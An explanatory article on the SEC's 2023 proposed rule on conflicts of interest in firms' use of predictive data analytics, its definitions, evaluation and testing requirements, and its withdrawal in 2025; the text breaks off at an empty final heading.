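# The SEC's 2023 Proposal on Conflicts of Interest in Predictive Data Analytics and Its Withdrawal in 2025

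## How US law treated conflicts of interest before the proposal

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the US federal agency that regulates the trading of stocks, bonds, fund shares and other securities. In July 2023 it proposed a rule for firms that use predictive data analytics, its name for methods that infer patterns from data to predict or influence what investors do. If a firm's software put the firm's interest ahead of an investor's, the firm would have had to remove that conflict or cancel its effect, and telling the investor about it would not have been enough. The SEC never adopted the rule and withdrew it in June 2025. The rule would have added to a large body of existing law, and much of the dispute was about whether that law already protected investors well enough.

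### Brokers, advisers and how they earn money

Most American investors use a broker-dealer or an investment adviser. A broker-dealer, usually called a broker in retail trading, trades securities for customers or for itself. An investment adviser charges a fee to give advice on securities or manage portfolios. Some firms register as both. A robo-adviser is an adviser whose software chooses and manages the portfolio with little or no human advice.

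Brokers and advisers can both earn money in ways that conflict with their customers' interests. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), the release that set out the proposal, gives two simple examples. A broker that earns a commission on each transaction gains when customers trade more often, while the customers bear the added cost and risk. An adviser that charges a percentage of the assets it manages gains when a client moves money into an account it manages, even if the client would do better to leave the money in a 401(k), an employer retirement plan. At a fee of 1 percent a year, a $200,000 transfer brings the adviser $2,000 a year, whether or not the move benefits the client.

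Other conflicts come from outside the basic fee. Under revenue sharing, a fund company pays the brokers and advisers that sell its funds, which gives them a reason to favor those funds over cheaper or better ones. A firm that runs its own funds has a similar reason to prefer them. A firm registered as both broker and adviser can steer a customer toward whichever type of account earns the firm more. Firms may pass these incentives to their staff through quotas, bonuses and sales contests. SEC staff assumed in *Standards of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers Conflicts of Interest* (2022) that every broker and adviser has at least some conflicts with its retail investors.

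Like brokers that charge commissions, many commission-free brokers earn more when their customers trade more. They receive payment for order flow, in which a wholesale trading firm pays the broker for the right to take the other side of its customers' orders. Fortune (2021) reported that these payments made up about 80% of revenue at Robinhood, the best known of the commission-free apps. According to the SEC's *Request for Information and Comments on Broker-Dealer and Investment Adviser Digital Engagement* (2021), the practice is legal as long as the broker does not let the payments interfere with its efforts to get customers the best execution of their trades. In December 2020 Robinhood settled an SEC case in which the agency found, among other things, that the broker had not properly assessed whether its unusually high payment rates were worsening the prices its customers got.

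### Disclose, mitigate or eliminate

Under US securities law, a firm can respond to a conflict of interest in three ways. It can disclose the conflict, which leaves the interest in place and lets the customer decide how much it matters. It can mitigate the conflict by changing its practices to reduce the interest's influence. Or it can eliminate the conflict by ending the practice that creates it. For example, if a broker's staff earn more for selling one fund than for selling a similar one, the broker could tell customers about the difference in pay, cap what staff can earn across all comparable funds, or stop selling the better-paying fund.

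An investment adviser is a fiduciary, legally bound to serve the client's best interest and not to put its own first. The duty comes from the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, although neither the Act nor the SEC's rules spell it out. The fullest official account is the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), which divides it into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires advice in the client's best interest, based on the client's objectives. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser either to eliminate a conflict or to disclose it fully and fairly enough for the client to give informed consent, which the adviser may sometimes infer without a signature. The Supreme Court had already said in 1963 that Congress intended the Act to "eliminate, or at least to expose" conflicts that might bias advice.

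Some conflicts are too complex to disclose clearly enough for a client to consent to them. In the 2022 bulletin, SEC staff said that an adviser with such a conflict should mitigate it enough to explain it fairly, or eliminate it if that isn't possible. The bulletin was staff guidance, not a rule, but the SEC applied similar reasoning to complex software in 2023.

Brokers work under a different standard, Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI), which the SEC adopted in June 2019. When a broker makes a recommendation to a retail customer, it must act in that customer's best interest and must not place its own interest ahead. The rule breaks this down into obligations of disclosure, care, conflict management and compliance. The conflict obligation matters most here, and the text in the eCFR's *Regulation best interest* matches different conflicts to different responses:

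| Conflict tied to a recommendation | What the broker's policies must do |
|---|---|
| Any conflict of interest | Disclose it at a minimum, or eliminate it |
| An incentive acting on an individual employee | Mitigate it |
| A restricted menu, such as in-house funds only | Disclose it, and prevent it from producing recommendations that put the firm first |
| Sales contests, quotas, bonuses and non-cash rewards for selling specific securities, or types of securities, within a limited period | Eliminate them |

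Both standards limit what a firm may recommend even after it discloses its conflicts. A broker must have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest, and an adviser's duty of care has a similar effect.

The second row of the table nonetheless fits software poorly. The explicit duty to mitigate covers conflicts that create an incentive for a natural person, such as a salesperson on commission. When a program generates the recommendation, there may be no salesperson whose pay the firm could adjust. The firm still has its own interest in the revenue, which the conflict obligation generally requires it at least to disclose. The care obligation still applies to what the program recommends, so the customer's protection depends on the quality of each recommendation rather than on mitigation of the incentive behind it.

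### Prompts that are not recommendations

A larger difficulty is that Reg BI applies only to recommendations, a term the rule does not define. Whether a message qualifies depends on the facts. The factors the SEC listed in its 2021 request include whether someone could reasonably view the message as a "call to action" and whether it would reasonably influence an investor to trade a particular security or group of securities. A message is more likely to qualify the more closely a firm tailors it to one customer or a targeted group.

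A message that urges a particular customer to buy a particular stock would clearly be a recommendation, but much of what investing apps send is harder to classify. The SEC's examples included alerts that a stock is up or down, lists of the day's biggest price moves, and reminders that a certain number of days have passed since the customer last traded. Such a reminder names no security, but it is likely to lead to a trade. The SEC said only that such a prompt may be a recommendation, depending on the circumstances.

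In other settings, "recommendation" has a broad meaning. According to the SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* guide, a broker that agrees to monitor a customer's account makes an implicit recommendation to hold the investments in it. Reg BI can therefore apply even when the broker sends the customer nothing. A broker that sends several alerts a day, however, might not be covered.

Robinhood argued in a 2021 letter to the SEC that Reg BI did not apply to it because the agency had expressly excluded self-directed brokerage, where customers pick their own trades. Pace University's investor rights clinic, however, told the SEC that retail investors, especially novices, believe they are getting advice when they see lists of top movers, analyst ratings and push notifications. Many participants in the clinic's survey thought these features had influenced their decisions.

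When Reg BI does not apply, a broker is not bound by its requirement to act in the customer's best interest. The broker must still follow the antifraud laws and the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, which include a general duty of fair dealing and standards for communications with the public. The SEC saw the missing best-interest requirement as a gap, which was mainly in the law on brokers. An adviser's fiduciary duty covers the entire relationship with the client, including prompts, so for advisers the bigger change in the proposal would have been that disclosing a conflict was no longer enough.

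### What an objective is

The proposal targeted the objective of a system, which neither standard mentions. An objective is the quantity that a system is built or trained to maximize or minimize.

A brokerage app might send each customer one notification a day, chosen to maximize the number of trades. The broker would train a model on records of past notifications and whether each recipient traded within the hour. The model would estimate the probability that a given customer will trade after receiving a given message. Each morning, the system would score every available message for every customer and send each customer the one with the highest score.

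Suppose the model estimates that a typical customer has a 6 percent chance of trading after an alert that a popular stock has fallen sharply, and a 1 percent chance after a suggestion to add to a retirement account. The system sends the alert. If the estimates are right, a million such customers will make about 60,000 trades within the hour instead of 10,000. The calculation includes neither the customers' gains and losses nor the broker's revenue, but under payment for order flow the broker earns money on each trade, so the number of trades serves as a proxy for revenue. Nobody at the firm has to intend any harm to customers. If the broker trained the same model to predict customers' returns after costs, the system would probably send quite different notifications, even with the same customers and the same messages to choose from.

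It was unclear how many brokers ran systems like this. When the SEC (2021) announced its request for comment, its chair, Gary Gensler, said that such tools often have "an optimization function" meant to increase revenue, data collection or time spent on the platform. But in the request, the SEC asked firms what their models' objective functions were, with revenue generation as the example, which suggests that the agency did not yet have a firm answer. Two years later, the SEC wrote in the proposing release that some trading apps use predictive analytics and detailed user data to increase engagement and trading. In a footnote, it supported this statement with a web article on the ten "best" AI stock trading bots, which is weak evidence for a claim about how brokers treat their customers.

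### From GameStop to the request for comment

Robinhood pioneered the combination of commission-free trading and payment for order flow, and its app let people open an account and start trading within minutes. More than half of the customers who funded Robinhood accounts between January 2015 and March 2021 said it was their first brokerage account. By some estimates, individual investors accounted for about 20 percent of US stock market activity in the first half of 2021, up from 10 percent over the prior year. These figures come from a 2022 report by the majority staff of the House Financial Services Committee.

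Congress took an interest because of GameStop, a video game retailer. Institutional investors had bet that its share price would fall. In January 2021, many individual investors, encouraging one another on social media, bought the shares. Between January 25 and 28, the price rose more than 530 percent to a peak of $483, according to a separate House Financial Services Committee memorandum. On January 28, Robinhood and several other brokers restricted trading in GameStop and similar stocks, and Robinhood allowed customers only to close existing positions. The value of the GameStop shares its customers held fell from a peak of $2.6 billion before the restrictions to $1.2 billion the next day.

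The surge in trading had sharply increased the collateral that brokers must post while trades settle. This was the immediate cause of the restrictions, and it had little to do with software or its objectives. By the majority staff's account, Robinhood would have defaulted that morning if the clearing organization had not waived the largest part of its requirement. But the episode led Congress to examine the whole business model. The House committee held hearings on February 18, March 17 and May 6, 2021, and the Senate Banking Committee also held one. Lawmakers and witnesses discussed settlement times, short selling, payment for order flow and the game-like features of trading apps. In July the House committee voted 28 to 23 to approve a bill ordering a government study of how those features affect investors.

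On August 27, 2021, the SEC requested information on digital engagement practices, its term for design features meant to engage retail investors on a website or app. Its examples included badges, leaderboards, streaks, chatbots and the digital confetti that some apps showed when a customer placed an order. The SEC said these features might push people into frequent or risky trading, but might also make investing easier to approach or encourage people to save more for retirement. It asked firms whether they had tested the features' effect on trading, and whether that effect was statistically significant. It also asked whether optimization affects when a prompt becomes a recommendation, which connected the gap in Reg BI with the idea of an optimization objective for the first time in this rulemaking.

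The SEC received more than 2,300 comments, including short "feedback flyers" it had designed for individual investors. One respondent, a professional game designer, described friends who had taken up day trading through such apps and now "talk more like gamblers than actual investors." Respondents were not a representative sample of app users because they chose to take part, so their answers are better evidence of how strongly they felt than of how common the harm was. The North American Securities Administrators Association, which represents state regulators, wanted guidance on when these prompts count as recommendations, focused on how technology affects investor behavior. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade group, generally opposed new rules, guidance or interpretations.

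In October 2021 the SEC's staff published a report on the GameStop events, which listed digital engagement practices and payment for order flow among four areas for further study (SEC, 2021). The staff warned that payment for order flow might lead brokers to "find novel ways to increase customer trading" (quoted in Fortune). They left open the question of whether confetti and similar features cause people to trade more.

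### From proposal to rule

A request for comment does not commit an agency to any further action. To make a binding rule, a US agency normally has to publish a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with the legal authority for the rule and either its planned text or a description of it. The public then has a set period to comment. The agency must consider the significant comments before it adopts a final rule, which may differ from the proposal, and anyone the rule harms can challenge it in court. At the SEC, proposing a rule and adopting it each require a majority vote of the commissioners, of whom there are five when every seat is filled. A proposal is not binding before it is adopted, and the agency can revise it, leave it pending or withdraw it. The SEC (2023) proposed its rule on predictive data analytics in July 2023 but never adopted it.

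- **January 28, 2021:** Robinhood and other brokers restrict trading in GameStop and similar stocks.
- **February 18 to May 6, 2021:** The House Financial Services Committee holds three hearings on the episode.
- **August 27, 2021:** The SEC requests comment on digital engagement practices, with a deadline of October 1.
- **October 18, 2021:** The SEC publishes its staff's report on the GameStop events.
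- **August 3, 2022:** SEC staff issue their bulletin on conflicts of interest under Reg BI and the fiduciary duty.
- **July 26, 2023:** The SEC proposes the predictive data analytics rule.
- **August 9, 2023:** The proposal appears in the Federal Register, with comments due by October 10.
- **June 2025:** The SEC withdraws the proposal.

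## What the proposal covered

The SEC proposed two nearly identical rules, one for brokers and one for investment advisers. Both depended on the same few terms, whose definitions differed somewhat from their everyday meanings. A firm would have had to evaluate and test any "covered technology" that it used, or could foreseeably use, in an "investor interaction." If the technology took the firm's interest into account, the firm would have had a "conflict of interest" and would have had to decide whether that interest came ahead of the investor's.

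The rules would have applied to every broker-dealer and to every adviser registered, or required to register, with the SEC. In early 2023 there were 15,402 registered advisers and 3,504 registered broker-dealers, and about 73.5 percent of the broker-dealers reported business with retail customers. The rules would not have covered the many smaller advisers that register with a state instead, or exempt reporting advisers, which mostly manage private funds and file reports with the SEC without registering. The SEC asked the public whether to include these two groups.

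### Covered technology

The proposal defined a covered technology as any analytical, technological or computational function, algorithm, model or similar process that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes." Almost any tool a firm might use is a function, model or process of some kind, so whether it was covered depended on whether it did at least one of the five things listed in the quoted phrase.

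Optimizing for something means treating it as an objective, as when an app picks the notification most likely to produce a trade. The rule text did not distinguish predicting from forecasting, but in a footnote the SEC described forecasting as estimating a future value from data with a time component, and prediction as the broader task of estimating unknown data from known data. For example, estimating next year's stock returns from past returns would be forecasting, while estimating a customer's risk tolerance from their past purchases would be prediction.

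The terms "guide" and "direct" refer to a tool's influence on people. The SEC had in mind design features and messages that "nudge, prompt, cue, solicit, or influence" what investors do. It asked commenters whether the two terms were redundant, so it had apparently not settled how they differed.

Investment-related behavior included buying, selling and holding securities, trading more often, and referring other people to the firm. Outcomes could be things other than investor behavior, such as the return on a stock. A model that predicted returns was therefore a covered technology even if nobody had built it to influence customers. The definition also included prompts that encouraged trading without predicting anything.

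The SEC's examples of covered technology ranged from advanced machine learning to spreadsheet models. One was a conditional autoencoder, a type of neural network that a firm might use to predict stock returns. Another was a spreadsheet that uses past correlations between the business cycle and the returns on different asset classes to calculate the best mix to recommend. The rule would have covered the model in the spreadsheet but not the spreadsheet program itself, so a firm would not have had to evaluate its use of the same program to store clients' phone numbers.

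The proposal's examples of covered technology also included software that sends people selected research reports based on their spending, their browsing on the firm's website or their social media posts, because it can influence what they buy. Off-the-shelf language software that a firm licenses to draft or revise advertisements was covered too, because the advertisements direct people to the firm's services. The proposal applied whether a firm built a tool itself or licensed it from a vendor.

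Tools that only inform investors fell outside the definition. The SEC's example was a web page that shows an account's current balance and past performance without predicting future results or guiding the investor toward any action. If the firm had added an estimate of the account's value at retirement, the model behind the estimate would presumably have met the definition, because it would forecast an investment outcome.

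The proposal did not cover tools whose predictions have nothing to do with investing, such as software that predicts whether a customer would qualify for a credit card from the firm's affiliate. It also did not cover chatbots that reset passwords or handle disputes over fraudulent account activity, however advanced their language models.

The SEC worded the definition broadly so that the rules would still apply as technology changed. The proposal did not limit the definition to predictive data analytics and artificial intelligence, or to tools that firms use to give advice or recommendations, but the SEC asked whether it should add either limit.

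### Investor interaction

Under the proposal, a firm would have had duties over a covered technology only if it used the technology in an investor interaction, which meant "engaging or communicating with an investor." This included giving investors information, soliciting their business and exercising discretion over their accounts. The interaction could take place in any medium, including an app, an email, an advertisement or an in-person conversation.

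For brokers, the important change was that the proposal would have covered messages that were not recommendations, whereas Reg BI applies only to recommendations. The SEC said that the definition could include research pages with reports, quotes and charts, and email alerts about stocks in a customer's portfolio or on a watch list. According to *SEC Proposes Sweeping New Rules on Use of Data Analytics*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, it would also have included curated lists of the most active stocks or the biggest price moves.

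The proposal applied even when the investor did not use the software directly. A broker who emailed a customer a recommendation generated by a program counted as using the program in an investor interaction. The same was true of an adviser who read a program's analysis of a client's needs and then made a suggestion at a meeting, even if the adviser also drew on personal knowledge of the client. The SEC asked whether it should treat such indirect uses differently, since a conflict may spread more slowly through a human adviser than through software that contacts every customer itself.

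The rules could apply even if the firm sent the investor no message. Many advisers have discretion over their clients' accounts, meaning that they can trade without asking for approval each time. The rules treated the use of this discretion, such as a robo-adviser selling one fund and buying another overnight, as engagement with the investor's account. Dechert's *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI* (2023), another law firm's analysis, explains that this extended the rules to portfolio management even where the adviser had no contact with the client.

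A firm could use the same kinds of technology for its own purposes without triggering the rules. The SEC's examples were predicting how much cash the firm would need during the day, investing the firm's own money, and automating back-office work such as accounting and trade settlement. The agency reasoned that conflicts in these uses pose less risk to investors than conflicts in the tools firms use to interact with them.

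The SEC also treated order routing, the process by which a broker decides where to send a customer's order, as a back-office function outside the rules. Payment for order flow gives many brokers a direct financial interest in that decision, but the SEC reasoned that a broker does not engage or communicate with the investor when it routes an order. The rules would therefore have covered software that prompted a customer to trade, but not software that chose which wholesaler received the order. In a footnote, the SEC pointed to the existing duty of best execution, which requires brokers to seek the most favorable terms reasonably available, and to a separate best execution rule it had proposed in December 2022.

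### Interactions that did not count

The definition also explicitly excluded two kinds of interaction. The first was interactions solely to meet legal or regulatory obligations, such as asking a customer to confirm transactions flagged as suspicious by software the firm uses to comply with anti-money-laundering laws. The second was interactions solely to provide clerical, ministerial or general administrative support, such as a phone menu or basic chatbot that gives a branch's opening hours, reports an account balance or passes the customer to the right department.

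The word "solely" made both exclusions narrow. An interaction could have served both excluded purposes and still been exempt, but any additional purpose would have brought it within the rules. For example, advisers must deliver a disclosure document, Form ADV, to clients each year. Delivering it would not have been an investor interaction, but including a link to a platform with features that prompt people to trade would have been.

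The proposal would have exempted a chatbot that only answered routine service questions, but not one that could also discuss whether to buy a particular security. The SEC wanted firms to consider all the functions of such a dual-use tool when looking for conflicts, so the second bot would not have been exempt even if most of its conversations were about passwords. The agency asked whether dual-use tools should be treated differently.

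### Investor

The two rules differed most in whom they protected. The rule for brokers defined an investor as a natural person, or that person's legal representative, who received or sought services mainly for personal, family or household purposes. This excluded companies, pension funds and other institutions, but included people who had never received a recommendation or were not yet customers. The SEC did not define a prospective investor, and asked whether visiting a firm's website or downloading its app should be enough to qualify.

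The rule for advisers defined an investor as any current or prospective client, including institutions, or any current or prospective investor in a pooled investment vehicle that the adviser managed. Pooled vehicles, such as mutual funds, hedge funds and private equity funds, combine many investors' money in one portfolio. The adviser's client is usually the fund, not the people who invest in it, so a rule limited to clients would not have covered a fund manager's dealings with those people.

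Figures that advisers reported to the SEC show how much the broader definition added. Individuals made up about 51 million of advisers' 53 million clients but accounted for only about $19 trillion of the $125 trillion that advisers managed. Investment companies, such as mutual funds, accounted for $43 trillion, other pooled vehicles for $34 trillion, and pension plans and insurance companies together for $15 trillion. Much of the money in funds and pension plans ultimately belongs to individuals, so these figures do not measure how much of the added coverage would have benefited professional investors.

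The SEC explained part of the difference between the definitions, although Sidley wrote that it had not explained why they differed or why the adviser rule included institutions. In a footnote, the SEC said that brokers' existing obligations vary with the customer's sophistication, and that its focus for brokers was on retail investors. It also said it had included people who invest in funds because an adviser can use software to target advertisements at them or to design the fund's strategy, which raises the same concerns as using it on a direct client. It gave no comparable reason for protecting an adviser's institutional clients but not a broker's.

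The SEC asked whether to narrow the adviser definition to retail investors, and whether to exclude people who invest in collateralized loan obligations, which are vehicles that hold pools of corporate loans. It also asked whether to broaden the definition to include other kinds of vehicle, such as companies that mainly hold mortgages.

### Conflict of interest

Under the proposal, a conflict of interest existed whenever a firm used a covered technology that "takes into consideration an interest of" the firm, or of a natural person associated with it, such as an employee. This applied even if the interest did not run against the investor's, and however little weight the technology gave it. In ordinary usage, a conflict of interest requires two interests that can diverge. The SEC acknowledged that its definition was broader than an economic one it cited, under which one party to a transaction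 can gain from actions that harm the other.

In the clearest cases, revenue is an explicit input. A website might rank retirement accounts partly by how much each would earn the firm, or an allocation tool might give extra weight to the firm's own funds. Revenue could also be an indirect factor. For example, a technology might encourage customers to trade more often when more trading earns the firm more money, or to open margin accounts, which let them borrow to invest, when those accounts are more profitable for the firm.

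Some tools would have counted as having a conflict of interest even though they did investors no harm. In one of the SEC's examples, an adviser uses a single model to project a client's returns from an investment and the performance fee the adviser would earn. Including the fee was enough to create a conflict. In another example, a program tells investors to "hold steady" in a volatile market, but only after customers have withdrawn a certain amount of fee-earning assets. Because the withdrawals are a proxy for the firm's revenue, the program had a conflict even if the message was good advice. In both cases, the firm could have examined the tool and concluded that it did not have to change anything.

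A conflict could also arise by accident. For example, a tool might compare funds using current costs for the firm's own funds but old, higher costs for identical funds from competitors. The tool would tend to favor the firm's funds even though nobody designed it to, and the SEC regarded this as a conflict. An error that favored competitors' funds would not be a conflict under the proposed rules, though the firm's ordinary duties to its customers would still apply.

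The SEC set no minimum weight because, in its view, a firm often cannot tell in advance which factors matter. If the firm's revenue is one of three factors a tool uses, its effect may be obvious, but if it is one of thousands, the firm may have to test the tool to find out whether it affects the result. The SEC argued that without a broad definition, and the evaluation that followed from it, separating harmful factors from harmless ones "may be impossible."

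Giving a firm's revenue even a small weight can still harm customers. Suppose a tool scores funds out of 100, with 99.5 percent of the weight on a fund's quality for the customer and 0.5 percent on the revenue it brings the firm. An in-house fund rates 80 for quality and 100 for revenue, so it scores 80.1. An outside fund rates 80.3 for quality and 0 for revenue, so it scores 79.9. The tool ranks the in-house fund first although the outside fund is slightly better for the customer. If the outside fund had rated 82 for quality, it would have scored 81.6 and ranked first. The effect of the revenue factor depends on both its weight and how close the alternatives are.

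For the same reason, very large models were not automatically exempt. The SEC asked whether to exclude technologies that draw on huge datasets when the firm has no reason to think the data reflects its interests, and gave the example of a model trained on every book in the English language. It also asked whether to use a different term, such as "technology conflict," because firms already had duties concerning conflicts of interest in the usual sense.

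### Limits on whose interests counted

The proposed definition of a conflict of interest covered the interests of the firm and of natural persons associated with it, but not those of affiliated companies, such as a bank with the same parent. The SEC asked whether to add affiliates, noting that many of its past cases over undisclosed conflicts had involved them. One was a settled 2022 case against Charles Schwab, in which the agency alleged that robo-adviser portfolios held preset amounts of cash because this guaranteed revenue to an affiliate. Under the proposed wording, revenue that went only to an affiliate would not have created a conflict unless the adviser or its staff also had an interest in it.

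Under the proposal, firms would not have had to eliminate or neutralize a conflict that existed solely because they wanted to open a new account. A tool that tries to persuade people to open accounts still met the definition of a conflict, because it considers the firm's interest. This exception for new accounts did not cover promoting particular activities that are especially profitable for the firm, such as options trading. The SEC also suggested that a chatbot could be a problem if it solicited only people whose online data marked them as heavy gamblers because the firm expected them to make risky trades that would earn it more.

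### Six tools under the definitions

The table applies the three main definitions to six common tools. The last two assume a broker that receives payment for order flow on retail customers' trades.

| Tool | Covered technology? | Investor interaction? | Conflict of interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page showing an account's balance and past performance | No. It only informs. | Probably. It gives an investor information, though a firm might call it administrative support. | No. A conflict requires a covered technology. |
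| Chatbot that only resets passwords | No. Its task is not investment-related. | No. It gives only clerical support. | No. A conflict requires a covered technology. |
| Spreadsheet model that finds the best asset mix for a client | Yes. It optimizes an investment outcome. | Yes, once the adviser gives the client the result or trades on it. | Only if the model considers the adviser's interest, such as revenue from in-house funds. |
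| Licensed software that drafts advertisements | Yes. The advertisements guide people to the firm's services. | Yes. The firm is soliciting investors. | Yes, if it considers the firm's interest. The firm need not act if that interest is solely in opening new accounts. |
| Order router that takes payment for order flow into account | It can be. | No. The broker does not engage or communicate with the investor. | The broker's interest is present, but the rules would not have applied. |
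| System that picks notifications to maximize trades | Yes. It predicts and influences trading. | Yes, even if no notification is a recommendation. | Yes. The number of trades is a proxy for the broker's revenue. |

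## What firms would have had to do

A firm that used a covered technology in an investor interaction would have had to evaluate and test the technology for conflicts of interest, then determine whether any conflict put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's. The firm would have had to eliminate any conflict that did, or neutralize its effect. Because any firm interest, however slight, counted as a conflict, the initial evaluation would have found conflicts in many tools that the firm could then have left unchanged.

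These steps would have added to firms' existing duties. For example, even if an adviser had decided that a conflict was harmless under the proposed rule, its fiduciary duty would still have required it to disclose the conflict to clients.

### Evaluating each technology

A firm would have had to evaluate every use of a covered technology in investor interactions, and every "reasonably foreseeable potential use." Suppose a broker built a tool to help customers plan for retirement that its staff could also use to find customers who might trade options. The broker would have had to evaluate both uses, unless it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the second, such as limiting which staff had access.

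The SEC did not prescribe a method of evaluation, but the method had to be good enough to identify conflicts in how the technology had worked and how it could work once the firm deployed it. For a spreadsheet model, the firm could check whether the formulas gave weight to anything that favored the firm, such as revenue. For more advanced software, it might assign staff who understood both the programming language and the firm's legal duties. They would read the source code and documentation, and check what data the software used and how it weighted them.

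Firms that license software often cannot see its source code. The SEC would have let them rely on sufficiently detailed documentation from the vendor instead. Testing would then have mattered more, because the software might have undocumented functions that favored the firm. The firm, not the vendor, would have been responsible for complying.

How much scrutiny a technology needed would have depended partly on how closely people supervised it. Software that dealt with investors on its own would have needed more, since staff might not notice a conflict or a gradual change in its output. A tool that only wrote first drafts of marketing material would have needed less if trained staff reviewed the drafts before investors saw them.

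The SEC asked whether firms should have to evaluate a technology only when they reasonably believed it might put their interests ahead of investors'. It also asked how a firm could form that belief without first evaluating the technology.

### Testing and retesting

Because source code and documentation do not always show how software behaves in use, a firm would also have had to test each covered technology before first using it, before deploying any "material modification," and periodically after that. Adding a new asset class to an investment tool would have been a material modification, but security patches, bug fixes and minor performance improvements generally would not. The firm could have kept using the old version while it tested a new one, as long as the old version complied.

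Testing might also have uncovered sales practices that a model had copied from the firm's staff. The SEC gave the example of a chatbot trained to imitate conversations between a firm and its investors. If the staff in those conversations had favored the firm, the chatbot might do the same. The bias could be worse if the firm had chosen training conversations in which its staff overcame investors' resistance.

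For complex technologies, the SEC suggested A/B tests, which compare two versions that differ in one respect. For example, to find out whether revenue affects a ranking of funds, a firm could run the ranking once with its revenue data and once without. The SEC thought such tests could show which factors a system was optimizing, whether any of them was a proxy for the firm's interest, and how much difference they made. For a model too opaque to check by reading its code, a firm might need a more elaborate system that would record the model's outputs, measure how both the investor and the firm fared, and compare the results with those of alternative versions.

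Some models also change their behavior without anyone modifying them. The SEC used the term "drift" for cases where a model's outputs depart from what its builders expected because the data it processes in use differ from its training data. A model that keeps learning from the results of its own outputs can also magnify a small bias over time. For example, a notification system might send slightly more alerts about options than about other investments. Customers would then make more options trades in response, and the system, learning from those trades, would send even more options alerts.

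Drift would not have counted as a material modification, so it would not have triggered a new test by itself. But a firm that knew a model was prone to drift would have had to take that into account and might have had to test the model more often. The firm might also have had to retest a technology it began using for a substantially different purpose.

The proposal set no minimum frequency for retesting. The SEC considered requiring a test at least once a year, but reasoned that any fixed interval would suit some technologies badly. A recommendation algorithm that uses fixed data and a short questionnaire might not need a test every year, while a system that sends push notifications based on constantly changing data might need one more often. Leaving the interval open would have saved some firms unnecessary work, but firms would not have known in advance whether they were testing often enough.

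The SEC also asked whether to relax the testing requirement for small pilot programs, urgent fixes and technologies already in use. Relaxing it for technologies already in use could have made a large difference at the start, when firms would have had a backlog of tools to test.

### Models that firms cannot explain

The rules would also have applied to "black box" models, whose users cannot tell which inputs produced an output or how much weight each one had. The SEC recognized that large language models, which may consider millions of data points, could have this problem, and that a firm might not know what was in a dataset drawn from the entire internet. But it said that firms would still have to comply.

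The SEC wrote that firms "likely may not meet" the requirements if they could not identify all the conflicts associated with a black-box model. Later in the release, it said that using such a model in compliance with the rules would be "impossible." It suggested that firms could solve the problem by building in "explainability" features, which show why a model reached a result, or by restricting who could use the model and for what.

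Elsewhere, the SEC was more lenient. A firm that could not tell whether a technology put the firm's interests first could assume that it did, then eliminate or neutralize the suspected conflict. It might give factors that favor the investor enough extra weight to offset the conflicts it could reasonably foresee. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that firms must be able to identify every conflict. It is also unclear how a firm would decide how much weight to add without knowing how strong the original bias was.

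The SEC saw a drawback in exempting models trained on huge datasets when a firm had no reason to think the data favored its own interests. Firms might avoid testing their data so that they wouldn't find such a reason. The agency also asked whether the rule should be stricter and explicitly require every technology to be explainable.

### Determining whether the firm came first

Once a firm had found a conflict, it would have had to determine whether the conflict "places or results in placing" the firm's interest ahead of investors' interests. It could have left the technology unchanged only if it reasonably believed that the conflict did not do so.

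The SEC illustrated the difference with two versions of the model that projects both a client's returns and the adviser's performance fee. If the model only displays the fee, the adviser could determine that its interest does not come first, provided the investor does at least as well as if the model ignored the fee. But if the model screens out investments that have acceptable returns but would earn the adviser too low a fee, the adviser's interest does come first, because its clients lose investments they could otherwise have had.

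For example, suppose an adviser takes 20 percent of its clients' profits. An investment expected to earn them $10,000 would bring the adviser $2,000. A model that rejected any investment with a fee below $5,000 would drop this one, even if $10,000 was an excellent return on the amount invested. A model that only displayed the $2,000 fee would keep it, but the adviser might still reject it because of the fee. Displaying the fee is therefore harmless only if it does not change the adviser's decision.

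In both cases, the adviser can compare the results with and without the firm's interest included. If including it makes the result worse for the investor, the firm has put its interest ahead of the investor's. The SEC recommended this comparison for technologies that deliberately consider a firm's interest, and it is the closest the proposal came to an operational test.

Firms would have had to weigh the benefits to themselves and to the investor in light of all the facts and circumstances, and the SEC did not set numerical weights for this judgment. A fixed limit, such as a maximum weight of 1 percent on revenue, would have been easier to apply but would not have ensured that investors got the better fund, because even a weight of 0.5 percent can decide which of two similar funds ranks first.

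In one case, the SEC seemed to apply a different test. The program in that case sends its "hold steady" message only after customers withdraw enough fee-earning assets. The SEC thought a firm could reasonably leave the program unchanged if the message was mainly meant to stop investors from overreacting. This test considers the purpose of the message rather than the effect of the withdrawal threshold. The threshold may have made investors worse off, because without it the program might have sent the same helpful message sooner, or in volatile periods when few customers were leaving.

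The comparison is also harder when the firm's interest is the entire objective, as in the notification system that maximizes trades. Without that objective, the system would have no basis for choosing a message. The broker would need to substitute another objective, such as customers' predicted returns after costs, and the result of the comparison would depend on which one it chose.

### Eliminating or neutralizing the conflict

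To eliminate a conflict, a firm could have ended the practice that caused it or removed its own interest from the information the technology considered. The SEC's main example was a robo-adviser that steered clients into the firm's own funds when cheaper or more suitable funds were available. The firm could have removed any data that the software could use to identify those funds as its own. A firm whose software favored funds that made revenue-sharing payments could have ended those arrangements or stopped the software from considering those funds.

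To neutralize a conflict, a firm would have let the technology keep considering the firm's interest but prevented that interest from biasing the output against the investor. It could have added a counterweight by giving extra weight to factors that favor the investor, such as low costs or risk-adjusted returns in the case of the robo-adviser. It could also have changed the analysis so that other factors always mattered more than its own interest. A third method was to have trained staff check the technology's output and pass on only what was free of a harmful conflict. This method required staff between the technology and the investor, so it would not have worked for an app that sends notifications automatically.

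Neutralizing a conflict was a stricter requirement than mitigating one under Reg BI, which means only reducing the conflict. To neutralize it, a firm would have had to ensure that its interest no longer came ahead of the investor's.

The proposal did not explicitly require firms to test whether such a fix had worked. The SEC expected that some would choose to, and noted that a fix involving a lot of new code might be a material modification, which would need testing anyway. It asked whether to require a test after every fix, but had not decided when it withdrew the proposal.

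### When firms would have had to act

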